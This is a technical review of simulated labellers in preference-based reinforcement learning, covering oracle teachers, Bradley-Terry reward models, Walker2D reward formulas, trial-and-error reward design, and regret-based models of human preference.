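# Simulated Human Feedback in Preference Learning: Rule-Based Labellers as Stand-ins for People

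## Why researchers simulate the person who judges an agent

Reinforcement learning trains a program, the agent, by trial and error. The agent acts in an environment such as a video game or a physics simulator, a reward function turns what happens into a number, the reward, and training adjusts the agent to collect more of it. Some games have a score that can serve as the reward, but most tasks have no ready-made reward function. Christiano, Leike and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences*, gave the examples of cleaning a table and scrambling an egg. A designer can write a simple reward function that roughly captures such a goal, but the agent will often find a way to earn the reward without doing what anyone wanted.

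Preference-based reinforcement learning trains an agent from people's judgements instead of a hand-written reward. A person compares pairs of short clips of the agent's behaviour and says which clip in each pair is better. A neural network learns to predict those answers, and the agent uses the network's output as its reward.

In much of the research, however, a program takes the person's place. It scores both clips by a fixed rule, usually the reward function that came with the game or simulator, and reports the higher-scoring clip as the preferred one. Researchers call this program a synthetic labeller, a scripted teacher or a simulated teacher. The method is meant to do without a reward function, yet here one supplies every answer. There are good reasons for this, several of which come from the way the training works.

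### The training loop

Christiano and colleagues set out the procedure that most later work follows. They use "trajectory" for the sequence of an agent's observations and actions, and "segment" for a short clip of a trajectory.

1. The agent acts in the environment and produces trajectories.
2. The system cuts segments out of those trajectories and selects pairs of them for comparison.
3. A labeller looks at each pair and answers that the first is better, that the second is better, that they are equally good, or that the two do not bear comparison.
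4. The system fits a reward model, a network that assigns a reward to each step of behaviour, so that it predicts the answers collected so far.
5. The agent trains on the reward model's output as if it were an ordinary reward. Its behaviour changes, and the next segments come from the changed behaviour.

In the 2017 system these processes ran at the same time, and the segments lasted one to two seconds. To select pairs, the researchers trained several reward models on different samples of the labels and requested labels for the pairs where the models' predictions differed most. They called this a crude approximation, and in some tasks it did worse than choosing pairs at random.

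Step 4 needs a link between rewards, which are numbers, and answers, which are choices. The usual link is the Bradley-Terry model, which two statisticians published in 1952:

$$\hat{P}[\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2] = \frac{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1)}{\exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^1, a_t^1) + \exp \sum_t \hat{r}(o_t^2, a_t^2)}$$

Here $\sigma^1$ and $\sigma^2$ are the two segments, $\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2$ means that the labeller prefers the first, and $\hat{P}$ is the probability the reward model assigns to that preference. At step $t$, $o_t$ is what the agent observed and $a_t$ is what it did, with a superscript showing the segment. The reward model's output for that step is $\hat{r}$, $\sum_t$ adds the outputs over the whole segment, and $\exp$ is the exponential function. The predicted probability depends only on the difference between the two sums. It is 50% if they are equal, about 73%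 if the first is larger by 1, and about 95% if it is larger by 3. Chess ratings work the same way, with the difference between two players' Elo ratings giving the chance that one beats the other.

Fitting the model means choosing $\hat{r}$ to make the cross-entropy loss small:

$$\text{loss}(\hat{r}) = -\sum_{\mathcal{D}} \big( \mu_1 \log \hat{P}_1 + \mu_2 \log \hat{P}_2 \big)$$

The sum runs over $\mathcal{D}$, the store of answered comparisons. For each pair, $\hat{P}_1$ is the probability from the Bradley-Terry formula that the labeller prefers the first segment, and $\hat{P}_2 = 1 - \hat{P}_1$ is the probability that the labeller prefers the second. The labeller's actual answer is recorded as $\mu = (\mu_1, \mu_2)$. If the labeller chose the first segment, $\mu_1$ is 1 and $\mu_2$ is 0. If the answer was "equally good", both are one half. Pairs that the labeller could not compare are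 left out of the store. The logarithm penalises confident errors. If the model gave the chosen segment a probability of 73%, the pair adds about 0.31 to the loss, but if the model gave it 27%, the pair adds about 1.31. Christiano and colleagues modified the formula by assuming a 10% chance that a person answers at random, because people sometimes make mistakes even on easy pairs.

Neither formula depends on where $\mu$ came from, so a program can replace the labeller in step 3 without changing the other four steps.

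### The oracle

The simplest such program is the oracle. As Christiano and colleagues defined it, the oracle's preferences exactly reflect reward in the underlying task: when a query arrives, the program replies at once with whichever segment earned more. Writing $r$ without a hat for the task's true reward function, which the agent never sees, the oracle answers

$$\sigma^1 \succ \sigma^2 \quad \text{whenever} \quad \sum_t r(o_t^1, a_t^1) > \sum_t r(o_t^2, a_t^2).$$

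A simulated labeller needs a rule for ties. In Atari games with rare points, two clips often both score zero, and the 2017 oracle then rated them equal. Definitions of the oracle also vary slightly. For example, *Evaluating Feature Dependent Noise in Preference-based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) bases its "oracle teacher" on a discounted sum, in which later rewards can count for less.

The oracle's label is just as certain when the two sums are close as when they are far apart, whereas the Bradley-Terry formula above makes either label almost equally likely for a close pair. Some researchers therefore sample the simulated labels from the Bradley-Terry probability, as in *Learning in Context, Guided by Choice* (2026).

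### How the practice grew

Simulated answers are older than the deep-learning version of the method. In 2012 Wilson, Fern and Tadepalli, in *A Bayesian Approach for Policy Learning from Trajectory Preference Queries*, tested a learner on four control problems, among them swinging a two-link robot up into a handstand and keeping a bicycle upright, without asking anybody anything. For each problem they designed a near-optimal policy (a rule for choosing actions) by hand and built an automated expert around it. The expert measured how far each clip lay from what the target policy would have done from the same starting point, and chose the first clip with probability

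$$\Phi\left(\frac{d_2 - d_1}{s}\right),$$

where $d_1$ and $d_2$ are the two distances, $s$ sets the amount of noise and $\Phi$ is the cumulative normal distribution, an S-shaped curve much like the logistic one. The learner used this same response model to interpret the answers. Its assumptions about its teacher were thus true by construction, and the experiment, which succeeded on all four problems, shows that the inference works when they are. Christiano and colleagues later wrote that it was not clear whether the approach could work with real human feedback.

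In *APRIL*, Akrour, Schoenauer and Sebag (2012) expressed the expert's preferences as two simple rules "for the sake of reproducibility". Researchers still simulate feedback for this reason. The rule for a simulated cancer treatment favoured the course of doses that left the smallest sum of tumour size and toxicity after twelve months. The rule for the mountain-car problem, where a car with a weak engine has to rock its way up a hill, favoured the run that reached the top soonest or, if none did, came closest.

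Christiano and colleagues used both kinds of labeller. Contractors answered queries for most of the human-feedback runs, and the oracle provided a comparison. The oracle also supplied all the labels for the ablations, experiments that remove one component of a system at a time to see what it contributes. A year later, *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (Ibarz, Leike and colleagues, 2018) added recorded human play to the method and relied more on an oracle, which read the game's score and acted as the annotator in most of the experiments. Human annotators took part in only one of the training set-ups, for two of its four labelling schedules.

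Lee, Smith and colleagues (2021) then introduced *B-Pref*, a benchmark that gave researchers a shared set of simulated labellers. It has two walking tasks, two robot-arm tasks and six simulated teachers: a perfect oracle and five variants, most of which imitate some human failing. Later researchers have reused or adapted these teachers. In *PB²* (2025), the teacher ranks segments by true return but answers at random when two returns are close, a variation on one of the B-Pref teachers. *Deployable Human Preference Alignment in Robotics* (2026) takes its label noise from B-Pref and describes this as a common way to make studies that rely on scripted labellers more credible.

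Some studies still use human labels. *Video-Based Optimal Transport for Feedback-Efficient Offline Preference-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) supplements its scripted-teacher tests with a check using human labels, some of them from four participants outside robotics. *PrefMoE* (2026) uses recorded labels from crowd workers for its walking and maze tasks.

### What simulation saves

In the 2017 experiments, contractors spent three to five seconds on the average query, and an experiment with human feedback needed between 30 minutes and 5 hours of human time. Five thousand labels took roughly five hours of work, which would cost about $36 at the US minimum wage, compared with about $25 for a day's computing on a rented machine with a single graphics processor. These figures are for quick judgements of very short clips and for hardware long since superseded, so they are a poor guide to what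 feedback costs now.

The case for saving human labour is strongest when experiments are repeated. Christiano and colleagues concluded that labour had become about as cheap as computing, but their Atari ablations used 5,500 labels a run and three runs a game. Over seven games, that is about 115,000 labels for each component removed, or some 115 hours of a person's time. Ibarz and colleagues used a larger design, with nine games, three training set-ups with preference labels, three runs of each, and four schedules from 6,800 labels down to a sixth of that. Using people throughout would have required about a million labels and, at the 2017 pace, a thousand hours. At the 2017 wage, this would still have cost under $10,000, so money alone is a weaker reason to simulate people than it seems. It is harder to find people to label for a thousand hours at the times when the training needs them.

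Labels cannot all be collected before training, because the labeller has to keep up with the agent's changing behaviour. When Christiano and colleagues tried collecting every answer at the start, the reward model learned only part of the true reward. On Pong, one resulting agent learned to avoid losing points but not to score them, so rallies went on endlessly. People do not label at a steady pace, and the researchers traced one simulated robot's irregular progress to a contractor who had strayed from the usual labelling schedule. A new algorithm also cannot simply reuse the answers people gave to an old one, because it will produce clips that nobody has judged. Recorded human labels, like those in *PrefMoE*, suit the offline setting, where the collection of trajectories stays fixed.

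An oracle also makes runs repeatable. It gives the same pair the same answer every time, so a difference between two algorithms cannot come from one having a more careful labeller. *Accelerating the Learning of TAMER with Counterfactual Explanations* (2021), a study of agents that learn from a trainer's running feedback, argues for simulation on this ground, noting that because human feedback is expensive, researchers often test with only a few people and then mistake chance for an effect. The 2017 paper has some of this weakness too, with three to five runs behind each oracle curve and one behind each human curve.

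Some experiments need feedback that only a program can give. In one ablation, Christiano and colleagues replaced comparisons with the exact total reward of each segment, which no person could have supplied, to find out what the system loses by learning from comparisons alone.

The last reason, probably the most important for how the field works, is that a simulated labeller's reward function is known. As Lee and colleagues point out, nobody has access to a person's true reward function, so nobody can calculate how well an agent has satisfied it. When the labels come from a rule, the researcher can score the finished agent by that same rule and compare it with an agent trained on the rule directly. Without such a rule, evaluation is less precise. For example, Christiano and colleagues taught a simulated one-legged robot to do backflips from 900 comparisons they made themselves in under an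 hour, and they used a video to show that it had worked.

### Recovering a rule and predicting people

An experiment with a simulated labeller can support the claim that an algorithm can recover a known rule from comparisons. It can also support a different claim, about what the algorithm will do when people give the answers.

*CRED* (2026), a method for choosing which comparisons to ask about, uses simulated users to test whether its algorithm can recover known preferences. Each of the ten users is a list of weights on features of a robot's path. To make the users differ, the researchers drew 1,000 random lists, sorted them into clusters and kept the cluster centres. They then measured the correlation between the rewards the algorithm had estimated and the true ones. This tests the mathematics and the code without requiring any view about what people are like. If the algorithm fails even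 with perfect labels, the researchers at least need to explain why.

The forecast also depends on people wanting roughly what the rule rewards, judging a clip by something like its summed score, and not making mistakes that disrupt the learning. Kaufmann, Ball and colleagues, in *On the Challenges and Practices of Reinforcement Learning from Real Human Feedback*, want synthetic feedback at the core of any evaluation because it permits many cheap experiments and fair comparisons of sample efficiency and final performance. But they insist that it is not sufficient on its own. A program does not tire, get distracted, misunderstand the task or disagree with a colleague, and the applications that need preference learning have no true reward from which to build such a program.

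The two claims are easy to confuse because the same number can be used to support both. In *SENIOR*, Ni, Lu and colleagues (2025) propose showing the labeller pairs of clips in which a robot arm moves a lot and in clearly different directions, which they say people find easier to compare. They also steer the agent towards unfamiliar states that resemble those the labeller has favoured. To test the tasks quickly, they used a scripted teacher that reads the simulator's reward. One version of the method averaged a 97% success rate over six tasks, against 54% for the earlier method it builds on, and the abstract describes this as a gain in "human feedback-efficiency".

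But a scripted teacher ranks two almost identical clips as reliably as any others, so clearer judgements cannot have produced the improvement in those runs. More informative pairs and better exploration could have. The result is good evidence that the algorithm recovers the simulator's reward from few labels, but it does not establish how many labels a person would have to give. A person might need more, or might need fewer because easier clips could help human labellers in a way that they cannot help the scripted teacher.

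## How a fixed rule scores a trajectory, and what the score leaves out

Most of the rules that simulated labellers use began as reward functions for ordinary reinforcement learning, and their designers weren't trying to imitate a person. Some researchers write a new rule for the labeller instead. In both cases a designer decides what earns points and how many, and a different but equally sensible choice can reverse the labels.

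### Game scores and walking formulas

The easiest rule to obtain is a video game's score, since the labeller only has to add up the points earned during each segment of play. In their Atari experiments, Christiano and colleagues adjusted the score by limiting every reward to between −1 and 1, so a large reward counted no more than a small one. They also subtracted a penalty when an episode ended, in every game except Pong.

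Simulated robots have no score, so someone has to write a formula. A standard example is Walker2D, a two-legged robot that lives in a flat, two-dimensional world and has to walk to the right. The task's documentation, the Farama Foundation's *Walker2D*, gives the reward at each step, under the default settings, as

$$r_t = h_t + \frac{\Delta x_t}{\Delta t} - 0.001\,\lVert a_t \rVert^2.$$

The first term, $h_t$, is a bonus of 1 while the robot is "healthy", meaning its torso is between 0.8 and 2.0 metres high and tilts by no more than 1 radian, about 57 degrees. The second term is forward speed, the distance covered during the step divided by the step's duration of 0.008 seconds. The third term is a penalty for effort, where $a_t$ lists the six torques, or twisting forces, that the agent applies at the joints, and $\lVert a_t \rVert^2$ is the sum of their squares. Each torque lies between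 −1 and 1, so the penalty never exceeds 0.006 per step. An episode ends after 1,000 steps, or eight seconds, or as soon as the robot stops being healthy.

These weights produce some odd rankings. A robot that stands still for a whole episode scores 1,000, and one that walks at a metre per second scores about 2,000. One that sprints at three metres per second and falls after 200 steps scores about 800, although it covers nearly five metres. An oracle that compares whole episodes will therefore rank standing still above the sprint. If it compares one-second clips taken before the fall, it will rank the sprint higher, by about 500 to 125.

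Other designers combine the same ingredients differently. For a similar walker, *Robust Reward Alignment via Hypothesis Space Batch Cutting* (2025) uses a product:

$$r = \frac{3 \cdot \text{standing} + \text{upright}}{4} \times \text{move}.$$

All three quantities run from 0 to 1. "Standing" falls as the torso moves away from its proper height, "upright" falls as the torso tilts, and "move" is forward speed, capped at 1, so going faster earns nothing extra. The formula multiplies posture by speed, so a robot that stands still earns nothing. A torso 0.35 metres too low reduces the reward by about a quarter, whereas in Walker2D a robot in a deep crouch gets the same bonus as one at full height, as long as it stays above 0.8 metres.

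### Two walkers, three rules

In the first of two invented four-step clips, walker A moves at speed 1 and stays upright throughout. In the second, walker B moves at speeds 3, 1.5, 0 and 0. It is upright for the first two steps and lies on the ground for the last two.

| Scoring rule | Walker A | Walker B | Oracle's label |
|---|---|---|---|
| Speed alone | 4.0 | 4.5 | B |
| Speed, plus 0.5 for each upright step | 6.0 | 5.5 | A |
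| Speed cut off at 1, multiplied by posture | 4.0 | 2.0 | A |

The clips are the same in every row. In the second row, the label depends on the size of the bonus. If each upright step earns $b$, walker A scores $4 + 4b$ and walker B scores $4.5 + 2b$, so A wins if $b$ is above 0.25 and B wins if it is below. A designer who wanted a fast robot might choose 0.2, and one who worried about falls might choose 0.5. Both would have a reasonable walking reward, but the two resulting oracles would give this pair opposite labels, each with complete certainty.

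A person judging the same clips by the guide that Christiano and colleagues wrote for their contractors would apply priorities in order rather than add up weighted terms. For the two-legged walker, the first priority was that the robot's centre should move to the right, and height mattered only when robots were "roughly tied". Walker B travels an eighth further than walker A, and two careful contractors could disagree about whether that counts as a tie. For Ant, a four-legged robot, the guide put standing upright first and used speed as the tie-breaker, an order under which walker A would easily beat walker B.

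The guide also departed from a plain sum in Reacher, where a robot arm has to bring its tip close to a target. The contractors learned that being near for part of the clip and far for the rest was worse than staying at an intermediate distance throughout. If a rule subtracts the distance at each step, an arm at distances 0 and 2 gets the same total as an arm at 1 and 1. The oracle therefore labels the pair a tie, whereas the contractor should choose the steadier arm. A person might also mark walker B down for ending the clip on the ground. That judgement is closer to regret, the shortfall from the best possible behaviour, than to a sum of speeds.

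### Counting visits to a region

When no benchmark reward expresses the preference a researcher wants to study, the researcher has to invent a rule. In *Dynamic Policy Fusion for User Alignment Without Re-Interaction*, Palattuparambil, Karimpanal and Rana (2024) wanted to adapt an agent that already performs a task to one user's tastes, such as a driver's liking for a particular lane. In a small navigation task, their simulated user scores a trajectory by adding to the score for each visit to a favoured region and subtracting for each visit to a disliked one. The regions are lanes in a motorway simulator and paddle positions in Pong. Because the simulated user returns a score rather than comparing pairs, it is not strictly a preference labeller, but an oracle could use the same scores to compare two trajectories and prefer the one that scores higher.

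The count does not measure how well the agent performs the task, so an agent trained on the count alone can do badly at it. In the navigation task, where the agent has 20 steps to reach a target, an agent trained only on the count spent an average of 6.5 steps in the favoured region and almost never reached the target. An agent trained only on the task always reached it but hardly ever passed through the region. On the motorway, an agent trained only to avoid a lane avoided it completely but had 0.73 collisions per episode, compared with 0.11 for the agent trained on the driving task.

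Palattuparambil and colleagues dealt with this by combining two policies, one trained on the task and one on the count, and weakening the second once the agent had satisfied the user's wish often enough. The combined agent visited the favoured region about 1.5 times per episode and always reached the target. A person who likes a quiet street would surely prefer this, but the simulated user would score it lower than the agent that loiters, because the rule counts the tenth visit as much as the first. The researchers judged loitering a failure based on their own understanding of the wish, which they had not written into the rule. They could just as easily have written a rule that rewarded only the first visit.

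### Exact state and short videos

The rule also uses different information from what a person sees. Walker2D's program has the height of the torso, the angle and turning speed of every joint, and the distance covered in 0.008 seconds, so it can rank two clips that differ by a millimetre. The contractors in the 2017 robot experiments saw 1.5-second videos.

Some of the contractors' difficulties arose because they could judge only from what was on the screen. In the pendulum task, the guide warned them to expect many "can't tell" answers because the pendulum was often out of view. An oracle can read the pendulum's angle even then. For the Atari games, contractors had to play each game for five minutes before labelling, since it is often hard to tell from short clips what a game is about. The guide also told them to judge only what they saw happen and to ignore how the agent had got into its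 situation. This brought them closer to the oracle, which counts only the reward inside the clip.

Christiano and colleagues also edited the tasks, partly for the same purpose. The standard versions of their robot tasks penalised large torques, as the third term of Walker2D's formula does. A person watching a video cannot see torques, so the researchers judged that these rewards represented human preferences poorly and removed the penalties. The penalty in the current Walker2D is so small that it would seldom determine a label, but it can when two clips are otherwise almost equal. The reward model receives the agent's actions as part of its input, so it could learn to penalise effort from labels that depend on torques no viewer could see.

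The researchers removed early endings because they can hint at the goal. In the standard robot tasks, an episode stops when the robot falls over. If a half-trained reward model happens to give mostly positive rewards, a robot that falls stops collecting them, so the agent has a reason to stay upright even before any labeller has expressed a view about falling. Some of what the agent seemed to learn from preferences could then have come from the environment. The researchers made all episodes the same length and replaced the stop with a penalty for leaving the permitted range, which the agent still had to learn about.

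In its Atari experiments, "Deep Reinforcement Learning from Human Preferences" hid the ends of episodes from the agent and added a penalty for them to the oracle's score. Without the penalty, an oracle that only adds up points could rate a clip in which the player's ship is destroyed as equal to one in which nothing happens, because both earn zero. The contractors' guide, by contrast, described getting shot as "very bad" in several games. The researchers also covered the on-screen score so that the reward model could not learn to read it.

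The oracle in these experiments therefore used an edited version of the benchmark's reward, which the researchers had brought somewhat closer to what a human viewer could judge. This made their comparison between the oracle and people fairer than one using the original reward. It also means that their results are not directly comparable with those from an oracle that keeps the torque penalty or an environment that keeps the early endings.

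### The designer behind the reward

The simulator's reward, which papers on preference learning often call the "ground truth", defines what the simulated labeller prefers. But as a description of good walking, it is one designer's attempt, and designers usually develop such rewards by trial and error.

In *Eureka* (2023), a language model writes reward functions as program code. One version of a reward for running combined forward speed with penalties for energy use and for having both feet off the ground, and with bonuses for alternating the legs and keeping the torso upright. A person who watched the trained robot reported that it moved in a "duck walk", with the legs alternating properly but the torso very low. The formula already had a term for posture, but it was evidently too weak. In response to the report, the language model strengthened that term and suggested another for height.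 An oracle built on the earlier formula would have kept rewarding the duck walk.

Even a rule in long use can have faults. According to the version notes on the Farama Foundation's page, earlier versions of Walker2D gave the "healthy" bonus on every step, even when the robot was unhealthy. This did little harm as long as a fall ended the episode. If a researcher had ignored the ending and let the simulation run on, a robot lying on the ground would have received the same bonus as one on its feet. The bonus would then have cancelled out when comparing clips of equal length, and apart from the small penalty for effort, the rule would have scored speed alone, as in the first row of the table above.

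Booth, Knox and colleagues (2023), in *The Perils of Trial-and-Error Reward Design*, studied how often experts get reward functions wrong. They surveyed 24 reinforcement learning practitioners, 92% of whom had designed their most recent reward function by trial and error. They then used a small grid world in which success is easy to define, with food in one corner and water in another. The agent has 200 steps, can eat only when it is not thirsty, and has a one in ten chance of becoming thirsty at each step. Its true performance is the number of steps on which it is not hungry. A reward function for this task has four numbers, one for each combination of hungry or not and thirsty or not.

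Thirty people with training in reinforcement learning, most of them doctoral students, each had an hour to choose a reward function, a learning algorithm and its settings. The researchers then computed the best possible behaviour under each reward function. A function passed if that behaviour did as well on the true measure as the best behaviour under the plain reward for being fed. When food and water were in neighbouring corners, 25 of the 30 reward functions passed. When they were in opposite corners, only 14 did, so 53% of the experts had written a reward function that failed to specify the task in general.

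One participant's failure shows how this happens. The participant gave 1 to the best situation, being fed and not thirsty, and −1 to the worst, being hungry and thirsty. The other two combinations fell in between, with 0.3 for being hungry but not thirsty. This ranking is defensible, but the agent adds rewards up. It can collect 0.3 on every step by standing at the water and drinking forever, without the risk of becoming thirsty on the way to the food, so the best policy under this reward is never to eat. Most participants (83%) designed their rewards by weighing how good each situation was, and only 30% mentioned how rewards accumulate.

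The study also found that a reward function can work well with one learning algorithm and fail with another. The researchers trained agents on 5,196 reward functions under different settings of Q-learning, a simple learning algorithm, and ranked the functions by how well the agents did on the true measure. The rankings from different settings were almost unrelated, with correlations between 0.04 and 0.12, where 1 would mean identical rankings. Of the 22 participants who tried several reward functions and submitted one that worked at least in the easier layouts, 15 had passed over a function that did clearly better with at least one of three standard algorithms.

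These percentages are not error rates for benchmarks, because the study used a single toy task and allowed an hour, while Walker2D has had years of use and correction. The grid world also had an agreed measure of success for checking the rewards, which Booth and colleagues acknowledge many real tasks lack. Still, if people with training in the field cannot reliably choose four numbers for a grid world, the weights in a walking formula are unlikely to capture what viewers think of a robot's gait.

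### Is an arbitrary target good enough?

However, a researcher doesn't need a sensible rule to test whether an algorithm can recover a known rule from comparisons. A bonus of 0.2 for staying upright works as well as a bonus of 0.5, and a rule that rewarded falling over would also work.

The reward functions that simulated labellers use are nearly all of one convenient kind. In the 2017 robot tasks, the rewards were polynomials of at most second degree in the robot's measurements, and Christiano and colleagues noted that a simpler method than a neural network would have been enough to learn them. For B-Pref, Lee and colleagues chose tasks that give some reward at almost every step, and they gave the learner the robot's internal measurements instead of images, because sparse rewards and images bring difficulties of their own. The reward model therefore has to learn a fairly smooth formula from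 much the same quantities that the designer used to write it.

A person's standard may have neither property. Whether a run looks like a duck walk depends on how the whole body moves over several steps, and a viewer may care about things that are hard to express in joint angles. If a method succeeds with one smooth formula, that is evidence that it would succeed with others, but weaker evidence that it would succeed with a person's standard.

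Researchers could easily strengthen the test by changing the rule that the algorithm has to recover. Recovering all three rules in the table above, from the same robot and the same number of labels, would be stronger evidence for an algorithm than recovering a single benchmark reward. Changing the rule would also help with the problem that Booth and colleagues found, since an algorithm may do best under one reward function only because the two happen to suit each other. They did not test agents that learn from preferences, which train on a learned copy of the rule, so it is unclear how much such matches distort comparisons between preference-learning algorithms.

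## Whether people's preferences follow summed reward or regret

A simulated labeller with exactly the right reward function could still answer differently from people, because it also needs a rule for using rewards to choose between two clips. Most simulated labellers, like the oracle, compare the clips' summed rewards, or partial returns, and a learner that uses the Bradley-Terry formula assumes that they do. Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022) argued in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* that people instead judge clips by regret, or how far the behaviour in a clip falls short of the best the agent could have done.

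### Two steps towards a goal and two steps away

Suppose each step gives a reward of −1 and an agent starts five steps from a goal, where the episode ends. In one clip it takes two steps towards the goal, and in another it takes two steps away. Both clips have a partial return of −2, so an oracle labels them a tie, but almost anyone watching would choose the first.

Regret separates the two clips by taking account of where each one starts and ends. In a deterministic environment, where every action has a certain outcome,

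$$\text{regret}(\sigma) = V^*(s_{\text{start}}) - \Big( \sum_t r_t + V^*(s_{\text{end}}) \Big).$$

Here $V^*(s)$ is the optimal value of the state $s$, the total reward the agent would collect from $s$ onwards if it acted optimally. The expression in brackets is the most reward the agent can still achieve overall, given what it did in the clip. Subtracting this from $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ gives the achievable reward lost during the clip.

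| | Two steps towards | Two steps away |
|---|---|---|
| Value of the start, $V^*(s_{\text{start}})$ | −5 | −5 |
| Partial return | −2 | −2 |
| Value of the end, $V^*(s_{\text{end}})$ | −3 | −7 |
| Regret | 0 | 4 |

The second clip has a regret of 4 because the agent wasted two steps and needs two more to undo them. Knox and colleagues turned regret into a probability by keeping the logistic curve and replacing the difference in partial return with the difference in regret. A difference of 4 gives the first clip a 98% chance of being chosen, whereas the partial-return model gives it 50%.

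The two models differ most when the reward comes late or when a clip stops just before something happens. In chess, where only the result earns reward, a clip in which a player blunders away their queen has the same partial return as one in which the player wins a queen. Knox and colleagues also describe one car speeding towards a brick wall it has not yet hit and another that avoids a crash but gets scraped. Only the second car has lost any reward so far, so the partial-return model predicts that people will prefer the first.

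Labelling by regret could also reverse labels for Walker2D. In the earlier example, a one-second clip of a robot that sprints and later falls beat a clip of a robot standing still by about 500 points to 125. Suppose the best possible robot could sprint for the whole episode at about 4 points a step. Standing still for a second then loses about 375 points. Sprinting loses nothing if the robot can still recover its balance when the clip ends. But if the fall, 200 steps into the 1,000-step episode, is already unavoidable, the sprint loses about 3,200 points, and a labeller that uses regret will choose the robot that stood still.

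When outcomes depend on chance, the formula needs a correction because otherwise a lucky mistake would look like a good decision. The general version adds up the differences at each step between the value of the best action and the expected value of the action taken. Buying a lottery ticket then counts as a mistake even if the ticket wins. Knox and colleagues suspect that people can judge either the decision or the outcome, depending on how they are trained and asked.

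### The delivery study

Knox and colleagues built a delivery game on a ten-by-ten grid to find out which model describes people better. A van receives a reward of +50 for reaching its destination and −50 for hitting a sheep, and either event ends the episode. Each move earns −1 on ordinary road and −2 on brick. Some squares hold a coin worth +1 or a roadblock worth −1.

The researchers recruited 143 people through Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small paid tasks. The participants saw the rewards as amounts of money and learned the rules by driving the van themselves. They then compared 40 to 50 pairs of three-step clips. The researchers discarded 58 people who did badly on a test of the rules and another 35 who had at least once preferred a clip in which the van hit a sheep over one in which it did not. That left 50 people and 1,812 preferences.

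The researchers gave both models the game's true rewards, fitted only a scaling factor, and tested how well each predicted answers not used in the fitting. They measured this with the cross-entropy loss used to train reward models, averaged over the pairs. Guessing 50% every time gives a loss of 0.69. The partial-return model's loss was 0.62 and the regret model's was 0.57.

Regret was the better predictor, but neither model predicted these people well. A loss of 0.62 is roughly equivalent to assigning a probability of 54% to each answer a participant gave, and 0.57 to assigning about 57%. Some of the loss was unavoidable, since an answer of "same" gives any model a loss of at least 0.69. Still, a simulated labeller that followed regret exactly would be far more predictable than the participants were.

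A second analysis shows more directly what the partial-return model leaves out. Knox and colleagues took pairs of clips with the same difference in partial return and checked whether the change in $V^*$ between the start and end of each clip still affected the answers. It did, with a correlation of about 0.3 in both groups of pairs that were large and varied enough to test. The participants were therefore considering where the van started and ended up, as well as the money it gained or lost on the way.

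The size of the gap may not generalise. The researchers chose many pairs on which the two models disagree, so the gap would probably be smaller for ordinary pairs. They also taught participants the reward function, whereas a person watching a robot walk judges it by their own standard. Finally, the evidence comes from one small map. The researchers had made the best route hard to work out from most squares, but people could at least recognise bad driving. The regret model depends on viewers being able to tell good behaviour from bad, which is less likely in a task they do not understand.

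The researchers also trained reward models on the human answers. With about 180 answers or more, both assumptions always led to near-optimal driving, though the regret model usually did slightly better. With sets of about 18 to 90 answers, the regret model led to near-optimal driving more often. The researchers had collected a second batch of comparisons specifically to improve the partial-return model's results. Without that batch, the partial-return model produced driving worse than random moves.

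### What an oracle's labels leave undetermined

Knox and colleagues proved that, even if people could be persuaded to answer exactly as an oracle does, an unlimited number of their answers may not be enough to find the best behaviour.

One of their examples offers a safe action worth 0 and a risky one that either wins a prize or loses 10, with equal chances. The risky action is worth 0.5 on average if the prize is 11 and −0.5 if it is 9, so the agent should take it only in the first case. But an oracle that compares single outcomes by summed reward ranks winning above safety and safety above losing in both cases, so a learner cannot tell from its labels which action is right. A noiseless labeller that goes by regret would prefer both risky outcomes to the safe one when the prize is 11, and the safe one to both when the prize is 9.

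Sampling the labels from the Bradley-Terry probability solves this in principle, because the rate of contrary labels depends on the size of the prize. In practice, comparing the win with the safe outcome would produce only about one contrary label in 60,000 if the prize is 11, and one in 8,000 if it is 9.

Sampling doesn't reveal whether a constant has been added to every step's reward. The constant raises the totals of two equally long clips by the same amount, so their difference, and with it the probability of each label, stays the same. In the goal example, rewards of −1 and +1 per step produce the same label probabilities, even though an agent maximizing its total reward would reach the goal quickly under the first and never reach it under the second.

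Regret doesn't have this problem, because changing which behaviour is best also changes the regret of the clips. Knox and colleagues proved that unlimited labels based on regret always identify the best behaviour, with or without noise. That is a reason to want people to answer by regret, but only the delivery study gives evidence about whether they do.

### Mistaking advantage for reward

Systems built on the partial-return model have learned a lot from human answers, which is puzzling if the model describes people poorly. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking It for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues) offered an explanation by working out what a learner recovers if it assumes partial return while the labels follow regret.

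The learner fits a number to each step so that the totals over the clips explain the answers. Regret is also a total over steps, so when the answers follow regret, the fitted numbers approximate the optimal advantage instead of the reward. The optimal advantage measures how much worse an action is than the best one available in the same state, so it is 0 for the best action and negative for every worse one. In the goal example, the true reward is −1 for every step, but the learner recovers 0 for a step towards the goal and −2 for a step away.

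An agent that treats these numbers as rewards will still go to the goal. If the highest number in every state is exactly 0, the best behaviour is the same under the mistaken reward as under the true one, because no action can earn more than 0 and an agent that always takes the best action earns 0 throughout. The mistaken reward can even be easier to learn from. The true reward in the example is the same for good and bad steps, so the agent has to find the goal before it can tell them apart, whereas the advantage marks each step as good or bad immediately. This is an extreme form of reward shaping, which means rewarding progress towards a goal as well as reaching it. In Knox and colleagues' tests on 100 small grid worlds, agents learned faster from the recovered numbers than from the true reward.

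The problem is that the labels do not determine the constant. If the learner adds 1.5 to every number, so that a step towards the goal earns 1.5 and a step away loses 0.5, the agent can step back and forth forever and gain 1 each time, which is better than finishing. If the constant is low enough that every such loop loses reward, the agent will head for an ending, which is right for this task but wrong for one in which it should keep going.

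These loops predicted the failures well. In 1,080 runs in small grid worlds, the researchers compared agents that used the recovered numbers as rewards with agents that simply chose the action with the highest number, which is the correct use of an advantage. The two performed differently in only 75 runs. In 73 of those, the researchers had correctly predicted which would do better, based on the most rewarding loop and whether the task should end.

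One remedy is to let clips continue past the end of an episode, with a reward fixed at 0 for each step after it. A clip in which the agent reaches the goal in one step and then waits for one step has the same regret as a clip of two steps towards the goal. To fit a tie between them, the learner has to assign the number 0 to a step towards the goal, which removes the stray constant. In the experiments, this moved the highest number in each state closer to 0, but not all the way. Fixing the length of every episode, as Christiano and colleagues did in 2017, also makes the constant harmless, and Knox and colleagues suspect that this is partly why the practice is common.

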